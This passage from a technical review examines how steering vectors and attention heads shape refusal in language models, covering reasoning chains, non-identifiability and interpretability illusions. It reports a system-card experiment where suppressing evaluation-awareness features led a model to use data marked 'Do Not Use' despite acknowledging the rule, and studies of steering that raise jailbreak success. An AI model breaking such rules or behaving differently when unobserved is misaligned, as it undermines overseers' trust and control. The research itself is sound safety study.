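$$(h_i + s)W_{QK}(h_j + s)^\top = h_i W_{QK} h_j^\top + h_i W_{QK} s^\top + s W_{QK} h_j^\top + s W_{QK} s^\top.$$

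The second and fourth terms are the same for every $j$. Attention depends only on differences between scores, so these terms cancel, and only the third can change which tokens the head attends to. The cancellation is approximate in real models because they also use the tokens' positions to calculate the scores. A harmful word in a prompt changes some tokens much more than others, so this cancellation would not occur.

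### Reading what the heads write

The direct effect of a steering vector through a head is easy to calculate. It always points in the same direction, whatever the prompt, and only its size varies. Cheng and colleagues call it the steering value vector:

$$\mathrm{svv}(s) = (s \odot \gamma)\, W_{OV},$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed list of scaling factors that the model multiplies into each activation before attention.

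They then used the logit lens to find the words that each of these vectors promotes. One vector they trained for Gemma 2 2B gave no recognisable words related to refusal when read directly, but it produced words such as "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never" when passed through individual heads. One head at layer 16 promoted synonyms of "forbidden" for all three kinds of vector tested. Another head suppressed words about harm, so part of the steering effect counteracted the rest.

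The decomposition shows that a vector that looks meaningless can still carry a recognisable concept once a head has transformed it. But Cheng and colleagues selected the words in their figures from the top 20 for each head, so these are easier to interpret than the full lists, which also contain code fragments and unrelated words. The vectors promote words for both harm and refusal, so the decomposition does not show which of the two makes the model refuse.

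Cheng and colleagues set about 85% of a steering vector's entries to zero in Gemma, 96% in Llama and 88% in Qwen while keeping most of its effect, using the average gradients to choose which entries to remove. García-Ferrero and colleagues found that the ten largest entries in their layer-42 vector made up only 1.9% of its total magnitude, and took this as evidence that refusal information is spread over many dimensions. But size alone is a poor guide to an entry's importance, because later layers may be more sensitive to a small entry than to a large one.

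### From detection to refusal without steering

Other studies trace refusals that arise from the prompt itself. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) looked for the attention heads that turn the detection of a sensitive subject into a refusal. Frank swapped a head's activation between a sensitive prompt and a matched harmless one, then measured how much the model's preference between continuations changed.

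In Qwen3-8B, the signal that a prompt was politically sensitive formed at layers 15 and 16. The best candidate for a trigger was a head at layer 17, which Frank calls a gate. It attended to the sensitive word in sensitive prompts and to punctuation in the matched ones, so where it attends seems to matter. Heads at layers 22 and 23 strengthened the signal. Removing the gate reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads tested.

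The gate ranked only 292nd when Frank ordered all 1,152 heads by their direct contribution to refusal words, so it would have been easy to miss. The top-ranked heads pass the result to the output, but they may be responding to something much earlier in the network.

The evidence for a single gate is limited. Swapping its activation moved the preference by only about 1% of the gap between the two prompts in one direction and 0.3% in the other. Frank ran the swap on only ten heads, so one of the others could be a stronger trigger. In Phi-4-mini, human raters found that the model still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests with the candidate gate disabled, but only eight with ten heads disabled across several layers. Control over the reply seems to be spread across layers, at least in that model.

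The results for Qwen3-8B also help explain what successful steering can show. Cheng and colleagues add their vector at layer 20, after the candidate gate has done its work. The model then refuses harmless requests without any trigger from the gate. The circuit they found leads from layer 20 to the output, and an ordinary refusal may join it partway or take another route. (The prompts differed too, since theirs were harmful requests and not political questions.)

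*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) gives stronger evidence that detecting harm is linked to refusing. In six models, it swapped only the outputs of harm-detecting heads between harmful and neutral prompts. In five of them, this changed how much later refusal heads contributed to the refusal direction. Putting the neutral output into the harmful run closed 20% to 35% of the gap in that contribution between the runs, and the reverse swap closed 39% to 71%. A common upstream cause cannot explain the change, because everything before the swapped heads stayed fixed. The rest of the gap must come through other components.

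Some of those components may be MLPs, which searches limited to attention heads would miss. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) calls a refusal circuit "MLP-dominant" when MLPs are its causally important parts. Cheng and colleagues found that about half of the most important connections in their circuits led into MLPs, but they did not examine what the MLPs do with the signal.

### When the model reasons first

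A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its reply, and the first token is weak evidence of whether it will refuse. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that the deepest layers of a reasoning model favoured openings such as "Okay" and suppressed "I" and "Sorry", even when the model went on to refuse. A first-token measure of refusal would misclassify these cases.

Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled reasoning chains and replies for 2,446 prompts and scored every reply from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The scores show how much the outcome depends on the chain, because fixing the chain would not make them more consistent if the outcome were settled before the reasoning began. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores.

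| Model | Prompt fixed | Prompt and chain fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the chain reduced the variation in every model. In GPT-OSS-20B almost none remained, so the end of the chain practically determined the reply.

Yamaguchi and colleagues then looked for the sentence where the outcome became fixed. For 32 prompts per model, they cut the chain of thought after each sentence and had the model continue from that point ten times. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was often fixed after the first sentence, and first sentences with nearly the same meaning could consistently lead to opposite outcomes. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The researchers suggest that the Llama model may have learned the form of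 deliberation by imitating another model's chains, though the two models also differ in size. They had chosen prompts for which the chain clearly affected the outcome, so the pattern may not hold for requests that a model always refuses.

### Activations and the written chain

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how much of a refusal lies in the activations and how much in the chain of thought. They took 100 harmful requests that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally refuses and steered the model away from refusal with a difference-in-means vector from the end of the prompt.

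| Steering during the answer | Chain of thought | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|
| No | Original | 0% |
| Yes | Original | 39% |
| Yes | Removed | 70% |
| Yes | Rewritten under steering | 94% |
| No | Rewritten under steering | 48% |

When the vector came from the end of the chain instead, steering reversed 43% of refusals with the original chain left in place. That is too close to 39% to show that either position is better.

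Steering reversed 39% of refusals when the original chain of thought remained in the text. It reversed 94% when the model could rewrite the chain, which let steering also change the reasoning that the answer followed. The rewritten chain alone reversed 48%, so the text carries part of the effect even after the steering stops.

Steering alone reversed 39 refusals, and the rewritten chain alone reversed 48. Even if no request appeared in both groups, that makes only 87, so at least seven of the refusals reversed by the combination needed both. This supports Yang and colleagues' conclusion that refusal in this model depends jointly on the activations and the chain.

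The 70% figure is harder to interpret because Yang and colleagues do not report how often the model answers with the chain removed and no steering. They take the figure to mean that the original chain actively reinforces refusal, but if removing the chain by itself makes refusal less likely, some of the 70% is not due to the chain counteracting the vector. They also did not test which sentences in the chain matter, and all the results come from one model.

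### A late change of course

A model's activations can also predict refusal during its reasoning even when it doesn't go on to refuse. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict refusal from last-layer activations and applied it along the reasoning chain. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the predicted probability of refusal rose and levelled off, then fell sharply at the last few tokens, which close the chain. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking showed little or no drop.

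The probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so the high plateau might reflect detection of harm rather than a decision to refuse. The drop is more clearly linked to refusal. Yin and colleagues identified attention heads that lowered the probe's reading at the closing tokens. Disabling 3% of the heads reduced attack success to below 10%, so at least some of the components behind the drop affect the reply.

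They also found that cutting the chain short made the models refuse more often, which seems to contradict the 70% result. The results probably differ because the studies used different requests. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model refused, so the chains had led to refusal. Yin and colleagues also included requests that the models answered, and on those the reasoning may have led the models away from refusing.

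*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studied models whose reasoning users can switch off, which leaves an empty reasoning section before the answer. Some heads that attended strongly to the empty section helped maintain refusal, and the most influential of these were in lower layers.

Directions taken from the prompt and from the chain also differed in all four models that Yamaguchi and colleagues studied. Their cosine similarity was low, and the best layer for the chain's direction was four to eight layers later than for the prompt's. Ablating either direction weakened refusal less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and ablating the chain's direction usually made the models worse at harmless reasoning tasks. A direction measured at the end of the prompt may therefore miss much of what determines refusal by the end of the chain.

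### Is there one decision point?

Resampling offers one definition of a decision point. After the model has written $t$ tokens, the probability that it will refuse is

$$q_t = P(\text{refuse} \mid x,\, y_{\le t}).$$

The decision point is the first token after which $q_t$ stays close to 0 or 1. A reasoning model can have a different decision point in each chain it writes for the same prompt. A chain can also have no clear decision point if $q_t$ drifts over many sentences, as it seems to in GPT-OSS-20B.

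The definition can misplace the decision for requests that a model always refuses. For these requests, $q_t$ is close to 1 before the chain begins, so the definition places the decision in the prompt. But as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, the model might work out its decision during the chain and still refuse every time.

Unlike resampling, steering tests whether altering the activations can still change the outcome. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, steering reversed 39% of refusals even after the model had finished a chain of thought that led to refusal. Ordinary sampling might almost never have changed those answers. The strength needed to cross the boundary probably also changes as the chain grows, since each new sentence alters the activations from which the answer starts. For a reasoning model, researchers would therefore need to measure this strength at several points along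 many chains, rather than once per prompt.

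## Does successful steering identify the mechanism the model normally uses?

Successful steering does not by itself identify the model's normal mechanism. If adding a vector $v$ makes a model refuse, then later layers respond to $v$, but the model may not use $v$ when it refuses without steering. To conclude that it does, researchers must also show that activations move along $v$ during unsteered refusals and that this movement causes the refusals.

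Successful steering may not identify the mechanism the model normally uses. Many other vectors may have the same effect, the steering vector may activate a pathway that ordinary prompts don't, or almost any vector of the same size may work.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a vector's effect on the output cannot determine the vector. Let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the model's next-token scores, $o$. At a small steering strength $\alpha$,

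$$o(\alpha v) \approx o(0) + \alpha J v.$$

Now suppose that $u$ is a direction that the output ignores, so that $Ju = 0$. For any number $\beta$,

$$J(v + \beta u) = Jv + \beta Ju = Jv.$$

The vectors $v$ and $v + \beta u$ therefore have the same effect, and since $\beta$ can take any value, there are infinitely many such vectors. Testing more prompts does not distinguish between them if $u$ has no effect on any of those prompts.

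The proof uses a local linear approximation. Its error grows with the square of the steering strength, and a push large enough to cause refusal may be well outside the range where the approximation holds. The proof also needs a nonzero direction $u$ that doesn't affect the output to first order, and such a direction might not exist. $J$ has a row for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 50,000, and only a few thousand columns, so its null space (the set of directions with no first-order effect) could contain only zero.

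Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the null space is large in practice. Across 200 prompts, they found that activations varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But how activations normally vary doesn't show which changes to them affect the output, and they acknowledge that they did not verify the link between the two. The count also could not have exceeded 199 in any model, because they used only 200 prompts.

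For refusal, a simpler version of the argument avoids this problem. If the boundary is flat and researchers measure only the log-odds of refusal, $J$ is the single row $w^\top$. In a 4,096-dimensional space, 4,095 independent directions are perpendicular to $w$, and adding any of them to $v$ doesn't change its effect on the log-odds. A successful steering experiment therefore reveals one number, $w^\top v$, and provides little information about the rest of $v$. Researchers could still recover $w$ itself from enough crossings of the boundary.

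### Tests on five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their prediction on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, but not on refusal. For each trait, they computed a steering vector $v$ as the difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts and added it at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-3B. They then repeated the steering with a random perpendicular vector added to $v$, and used classifiers to score the replies to 100 new prompts. Over ten random vectors, the average difference between the two conditions was about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. They treat anything below 0.2 as negligible.

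The same result would follow if the model read each trait from a single direction and $v$ were exactly that direction, because adding a perpendicular vector would then have no effect on the trait. Even a random vector not chosen to be perpendicular would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 1/64 with any given direction in 4,096 dimensions. So the test supports the claim that many vectors share an effect, but it isn't evidence against $v$ being the direction the model uses. The added vectors also had length 1, so they would barely have changed $v$'s direction if $v$ was much longer, as an unscaled difference in means can be.

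Agreement between two steered conditions also means little unless the steering worked. Venkatesh and Kurapath say it did, but report no effect size for $v$ against no steering. They do include an unsteered point in their plots of trait scores and measure how far $v$ moves next-token scores from the unsteered values.

That second measurement counts against their explanation. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length as $v$ moved the next-token scores 85% to 105% as far as $v$ did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. If these vectors lay mostly in the null space of $J$, they should have moved the scores much less.

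Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that the perpendicular addition moved the scores only 47% to 73% as far as replacing $v$ with a random vector did. But replacing $v$ also takes away its effect. If a random vector moves the scores by a distance $a$, and $v$ moves them by $b$ in an unrelated direction, the expected ratio is

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}},$$

which is 0.71 when the two distances are equal. In Qwen, where they nearly were, the observed ratios ranged from 0.67 to 0.73. The comparison therefore needs no null space to explain it.

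Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared each difference in means with the first principal component of the same activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. Two vectors of equal length at that angle can have the same effect, but that effect is at most 48% of what an equally long vector in the most effective direction would produce. It may also be that both vectors had little effect. A principal component has no natural sign, so unless they chose the signs to match the traits, about half of their ten components should have pushed the trait the wrong way. The differences stayed below 0.27 standard deviations in all ten cases, which is easiest to explain if the effects were small.

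One experiment found larger differences, with the perpendicular addition changing truthfulness and agreeableness by about 0.7 standard deviations on prompts similar to those used to extract $v$. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to variable classifier scores, but more variable scores have a larger standard deviation, which should make the figure smaller.

### A pathway that is normally idle

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an intervention can change the output through a part of the network that ordinary inputs never activate. They call this an interpretability illusion and illustrate it with a network of three hidden units. An input $x$ produces the activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

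$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x.$$

Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

Makelov and colleagues intervene by patching along a direction. They take the activations $h$ and $h'$ for two inputs and replace the part of $h$ along a direction $v$ of length 1 with the corresponding part of $h'$:

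$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\, v.$$

For inputs of 1 and 5, the activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching the third unit from the second run into the first gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which leaves out the third unit, gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is again 5. The first unit determines how much the patch changes the activations, and the second unit, which is normally inactive, transmits that change to the output.

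The usual tests of a steering vector would not reveal this. Adding the same direction raises the output, so the direction looks sufficient. Ablating it from $(5, 0, 5)$ leaves $(2.5, -2.5, 5)$ and lowers the output to 0, so the direction also looks necessary.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. In their test sentences, Mary and John go to a store, and John gives something to someone. The model should predict "Mary". Earlier research found that attention heads pass information about the order of the names through the residual stream, with little contribution from the MLP at layer 8. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream to reverse this information. The MLP has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the output. For the residual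 stream, they counted a direction as having no effect if it did not influence where the three heads that copy the name attend.

The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the model on average has no preference between the names, and above that it prefers the wrong one.

| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference | Wrong name predicted |
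|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP had an effect that the whole MLP did not, and removing the ignored part of the direction eliminated most of that effect. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so such a direction need not reflect anything the MLP has learned. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. It also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifted the later heads' attention between the names.

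Most refusal vectors act on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues consider less prone to the illusion. Everything that earlier layers compute at a token passes through it, so no signal can bypass the patch at that token. They also found no direction in GPT-2's residual stream after layer 8 that left every later component unaffected. Exact null directions like those in Venkatesh and Kurapath's proof may therefore be rare there.

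A difference-in-means vector is also somewhat less likely to work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, because it averages differences that real prompts produce. In the three-unit network, it is always a multiple of $(1, 0, 1)$, so it leaves out the idle unit. This safeguard weakens when researchers add the vector at other tokens or at strengths beyond the natural difference. Vectors learned by gradient descent lack it, because training favours any direction that changes the output, whether or not real prompts produce it.

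### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the method for training such directions, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the true direction in the three-unit network also fails the check of removing the ignored part. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into an ignored part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. With inputs of 1 and 5, patching with the remainder alone raises the output only to 1.8. The same calculation for the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6, so the true direction does worse on the check. Rescaling both remainders to length 1 makes them the same vector, so the check still can't distinguish the two directions.

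They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. A preference-based measure can show a large effect even when the prediction stays the same. For example, lowering the correct name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three with effects of this size would be enough to change the prediction.

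A second experiment by Makelov and colleagues, on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, has a more serious problem because they trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues expect such a direction to fail on other facts.

The underlying disagreement is about what counts as the true mechanism. If we choose different axes for the three-unit network, the "illusory" direction takes the role of the third unit. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network, but for real models they rely on the boundaries between components, since attention heads and MLPs seem to do different jobs. Wu and colleagues think directions like the one in the MLP are simply facts about how the network represents information.

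The reply shows that the check for ignored parts is unreliable, but a steering direction can still change the output through a unit that no ordinary input activates. It is also hard to regard the result with random weights as a discovery about the model.

### Different vectors, one circuit

The evidence from refusal is more encouraging about what happens after a vector enters the network. Cheng and colleagues measured how much the circuits for their three refusal vectors overlap, even though the vectors themselves have cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$, the overlap is

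$$\frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{\min(|C_1|, |C_2|)}.$$

In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, about 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for one steering vector also appeared in a larger circuit for another. Each circuit contained between 3% and 15% of the available connections, so by chance the larger circuit would include at most about 15% of the smaller one's connections.

The circuits through which two steering vectors act can overlap without being interchangeable. To test whether they are interchangeable, Cheng and colleagues steered with one vector while allowing only another vector's circuit to carry the effect. That circuit preserved most of the effect, whereas a random circuit twice its size preserved less than 10%.

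Much of a steering vector also seems unnecessary, since Cheng and colleagues could set 85% to 96% of its entries to zero and keep most of the effect. In one test on Llama 3.2 3B, keeping only nine of the 3,072 entries in a difference-in-means vector reduced its effect by about 5%. The remaining entries also overlapped across the three vectors more than chance would predict.

Steering still worked with up to about 40% of the vector's entries removed at random, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign of redundancy. But removing 40% of the entries at random also lowers $w^\top v$ by about 40% on average, much like reducing the steering strength. Steering may have kept working simply because the full vector pushed activations well past the boundary.

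These results are more consistent with the non-identifiability argument than they first appear. Vectors that point in very different directions can still act through the same later components if they differ mainly in parts that have little effect on refusal. In that case, cosine similarity overstates how much their mechanisms differ.

The shared circuit is weaker evidence about the model's own refusals. A vector added at a given layer can affect the output only through later layers, and some components there may matter for almost any change in the text. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal, so a sentiment vector might share many of the same connections. The three vectors were also not found independently. To test the circuit on ordinary refusals, researchers could give an unsteered model a harmful prompt, replace the circuit's signals with those from a matched harmless prompt, and see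 whether the model still refuses.

### Random vectors as a control

Steering with a random vector of the same length tests whether any change of that size to the model's activations would have the same effect. In Kompella and Mahajan's experiment on Sarvam-30B, a random vector caused about a fifth as many refusals as the harmfulness direction, so part of that direction's effect may have had nothing to do with harm.

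Outperforming a random vector is an easy test to pass, however. If a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has a cosine similarity of 1/64 with $w$, it must be 64 times as long as a vector along $w$ to push an activation equally far towards refusal. Almost any vector that researchers have selected for its effect will do better, even one that works through a pathway that is normally idle.

A random vector also points mostly in directions along which real activations hardly vary. A harder control would draw vectors with the same pattern of variation as real activations. Another would use the difference in mean activations between prompts that differ in something other than harm, such as grammar or subject, scaled to the length of the steering vector.

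Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a different check, which compares the model's behaviour with and without steering. The experiments concern evaluation awareness (the model's recognition that it is being tested) rather than refusal. When Anthropic inhibited internal features linked to this recognition, misaligned behaviour became more common. In one test, the unsteered model declined to train on user data marked "Do Not Use". After Anthropic inhibited a feature for fake or suspicious content, the model used the data while acknowledging that this broke the rules.

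Anthropic then asked whether the same features influence behaviour without steering. Researchers sampled ten replies to each of 100 prompts that tempted an earlier version of the model to misbehave. Among the replies that did not mention being tested, feature activity predicted which ones were misaligned better than chance, but only weakly. The researchers also measured activity on the prompt alone, so that it could not reflect what the model had already written, and the prediction was weaker still. Steering with a direction can therefore clearly change behaviour even when the direction explains little of the ordinary variation in that behaviour.

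Steering can also change an outward sign of a mental state, such as what the model says about it, without changing the state itself. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that similar steering in Claude Opus 4.5 made the model less likely to mention that it was being tested but had little effect on misaligned behaviour. A commenter replied that the vector might affect several traits at once, including the model's willingness to say controversial things. If so, fewer mentions of testing would be poor evidence that the model was less aware of it. A refusal vector raises the same problem if it changes the wording of replies more than the decision behind them.

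### What a convincing test would combine

A convincing test would start with pairs of similar prompts, one that the unsteered model refuses and one that it answers. The activation's position along $v$ should predict which prompt the model refuses, including on new prompts, harmless requests that it refuses, and harmful requests that it answers.

Researchers would then patch the activation's component along $v$ from each prompt into the other. Moving the refused prompt's component into the answered prompt tests whether $v$ is enough to cause refusal, and the reverse tests whether refusal depends on $v$. Because the values come from real prompts, they stay within the natural range along $v$. Researchers should also patch the whole activation at the same layer and token. If patching along $v$ has a much larger effect than patching the whole activation, as it did for the direction in GPT-2's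 MLP, it is probably not working through the normal mechanism.

The next step is to trace the patch's effect through later layers. If the patch works through the model's normal refusal pathway, it should change the outputs of the same attention heads and MLPs as an ordinary refusal, by similar amounts. If it works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use for refusal, some components should change under the patch but not during ordinary refusals. Repeating these measurements with vectors from unrelated contrasts would show which changes are specific to refusal.

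Finally, researchers would score complete replies and repeat the test after removing the parts of $v$ that seem to have no effect. If the shorter vector still passes every check, it is a better candidate for the model's own mechanism than the original, much of which may have no effect on the model.

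## How well do steering results hold across prompts, models and other behaviours?

Steering vectors usually work on average but often fail on individual prompts. They also change behaviours researchers did not intend to change, including refusal. Most of the evidence on reliability comes from multiple-choice tests of behaviours other than refusal, while much of the evidence on side effects concerns refusal.

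### Variation between prompts

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how steering varies from prompt to prompt. They used Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice method to extract vectors for 40 datasets, mostly about personality and attitudes, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Each question had two answers, and they measured the difference between the model's raw scores for them:

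$$m = \mathrm{logit}(y_+) - \mathrm{logit}(y_-),$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the trait. They steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to $m$. They call the slope of this line steerability.

Steerability varied widely within each dataset, and in several datasets steering moved almost half of the prompts the wrong way. The difference between two raw scores is the log-odds of one answer over the other. If a flat boundary separated the answers, steerability would be the same for every prompt, because each unit of strength would add $w^\top v$ to $m$.

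The answer format explains some of this variation. Some datasets were easier to steer when the trait's answer was "A", others when it was "B", and "Yes" and "No" showed a similar bias. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data, so the bias must come from how the model responds to the vector. Suppose a vector adds 1 to the score of the trait's answer but also adds 2 to the score of "A" through its effect on later layers. Then $m$ rises by 3 when "A" is the trait's answer and falls by 1 when "B" is. The average effect is +1, yet half the prompts move the wrong way. In many datasets, however, the answer format left much of the variation unexplained.

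These results may overstate how unreliable refusal vectors are, because free-form refusals have no answer letters. However, first-token measures of refusal could have a similar bias.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the conversation. Datasets that were easy to steer without the instructions mostly stayed easy to steer when they were added, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But steering was weaker on average, and vectors transferred somewhat less well when the instructions changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is a concern for research on refusal, because the prompts of most interest are often those that change whether the model refuses.

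### Agreement among activation differences

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examines why some behaviours are harder to steer than others. In tests on 36 similar datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, steering moved the model's behaviour the wrong way on about a third of all prompts. The share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

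Geometric properties of the activations best predicted how well steering worked. Steering worked better when the activation differences for individual training pairs pointed in similar directions to their average, the steering vector, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the line between their means.

Part of the first result may follow from the length of the vector. If all $n$ differences $d_i$ have the same length $L$, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector $v$ is

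$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{d_i^\top v}{L\,\lVert v \rVert} = \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{L}.$$

When agreement is low, the differences largely cancel and leave a short vector. Braun and colleagues mostly added vectors at their original length, so they also made smaller changes to the model's activations on datasets with low agreement. This could explain some of the weaker effects, but not why more prompts moved the wrong way in those datasets, since shortening a vector should weaken its effect without reversing it.

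By this account, the contrast between harmful and harmless requests should give a fairly reliable vector, because their activations usually separate well. Steering should be less reliable on overrefused prompts, which may also be the closest to the boundary, because their activations overlap more with those of other groups. Braun and colleagues' datasets do not test this directly.

In one experiment, vectors extracted from the same data with seven prompt formats steered about equally well, although the cosine similarities between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The formats differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer. With 200 to 500 training examples, repeated samples in the same format gave almost identical vectors, so a vector that is very stable under resampling can still depend heavily on the prompt format.

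### Variation between models

Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama 2 also tended to be easy to steer in Qwen 1.5, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset, not the model. But they compared only two models, and the rankings can match even when effect sizes differ between models.

In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that results differed greatly between models. Two of the methods compress worked examples of a task, such as translation, into a vector. The third, DoLa, is meant to make answers more factual by comparing the model's token predictions at its last layer with those at an earlier one. The original study of DoLa had used only the first generation of Llama. Da Silva and colleagues applied it to ten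 models, and accuracy on a multiple-choice measure from TruthfulQA rose in two, stayed the same in five and fell in three.

They trace DoLa's failures to its assumption that correct answers emerge gradually across layers. In the models they examined, correct and incorrect answers became more probable at the same layer, so comparing layers gave little information. None of the three methods uses a contrastive refusal vector, and the evidence for refusal is broader: Arditi and colleagues' method worked in all 13 models they studied. Still, DoLa's failures show that an explanation based on one model family can fail in others. Many experiments on where a model decides to refuse cover only one to three models, which is a reason to repeat them on more.

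### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Da Silva and colleagues count prompting, which is simpler than steering, among those baselines. The benchmark's result raised doubts about whether steering with interpretable features was worth the effort.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used labelled data to choose and name the features of sparse autoencoders, which then came close to the benchmark's reference score for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. The earlier poor results for sparse autoencoders may therefore have come partly from choosing the wrong features. Studies that pick refusal features by how active they are on harmful prompts could have the same problem.

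These comparisons matter more for controlling a model than for locating its decision boundary. A prompt that makes a model refuse changes its activations in many ways at once and has no steering strength to measure. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* also points out that AxBench asks models to include a given concept in their replies even when it is irrelevant. A method that does well on that task may still change refusal only by disrupting other behaviour.

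### Unrelated vectors can change refusal

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering vectors for traits such as self-awareness, sycophancy and openness also affect refusals. They steered Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then gave them 100 harmful requests, both plain and combined with two simple jailbreaks.

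Depending on the vector, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The average change across all vectors and strengths was much smaller, ranging by model from 1.5 to 4.2 points for plain requests and from 1.4 to 20.6 points with the jailbreaks. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made attacks more successful, as one might expect from a more agreeable model. A vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them less successful, which is harder to predict.

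The vector's angle to the refusal direction was a better predictor of its effect on attack success. For each vector, Li and colleagues measured how much the attack success rate changed per unit of steering strength and compared this with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. The cosine similarity explained 85% to 91% of the variation in five models, but only 2% in Qwen2.5-3B.

A flat boundary would produce this pattern if the refusal direction is close to $w$, because the effect of each unit of strength, $w^\top v$, is proportional to the vector's length times its cosine similarity with $w$. The high percentages are for one jailbreak, which Li and colleagues chose because it showed the clearest effect. Each regression also used only about nine vectors, judging by the correlation and p-value for Qwen2.5-3B.

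The relationship was steeper in larger models, which Li and colleagues interpret as greater sensitivity to the vector's angle. But the slope also depends on the vector's length, $\lVert v \rVert$, which cosine similarity ignores. In later work, two of the same researchers used smaller steering strengths for Qwen2.5-14B because its activations were larger at the steering layer. Some of the apparent increase in sensitivity may therefore come from longer vectors.

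The same vectors also affected responses to harmless requests. In the Qwen models, a vector pointing along the refusal direction sharply increased false refusals, and one pointing against it reduced them. The vectors therefore seem to change how willing the model is to answer in general, as a shift relative to a single boundary would.

### Removing the refusal component

If overlap with the refusal direction caused these side effects, removing it from the steering vector should prevent them. With the refusal direction $r$ scaled to length 1, Li and colleagues used

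$$v_\perp = v - (r^\top v)\,r.$$

This reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25% in five models and 11% in Qwen2.5-3B.

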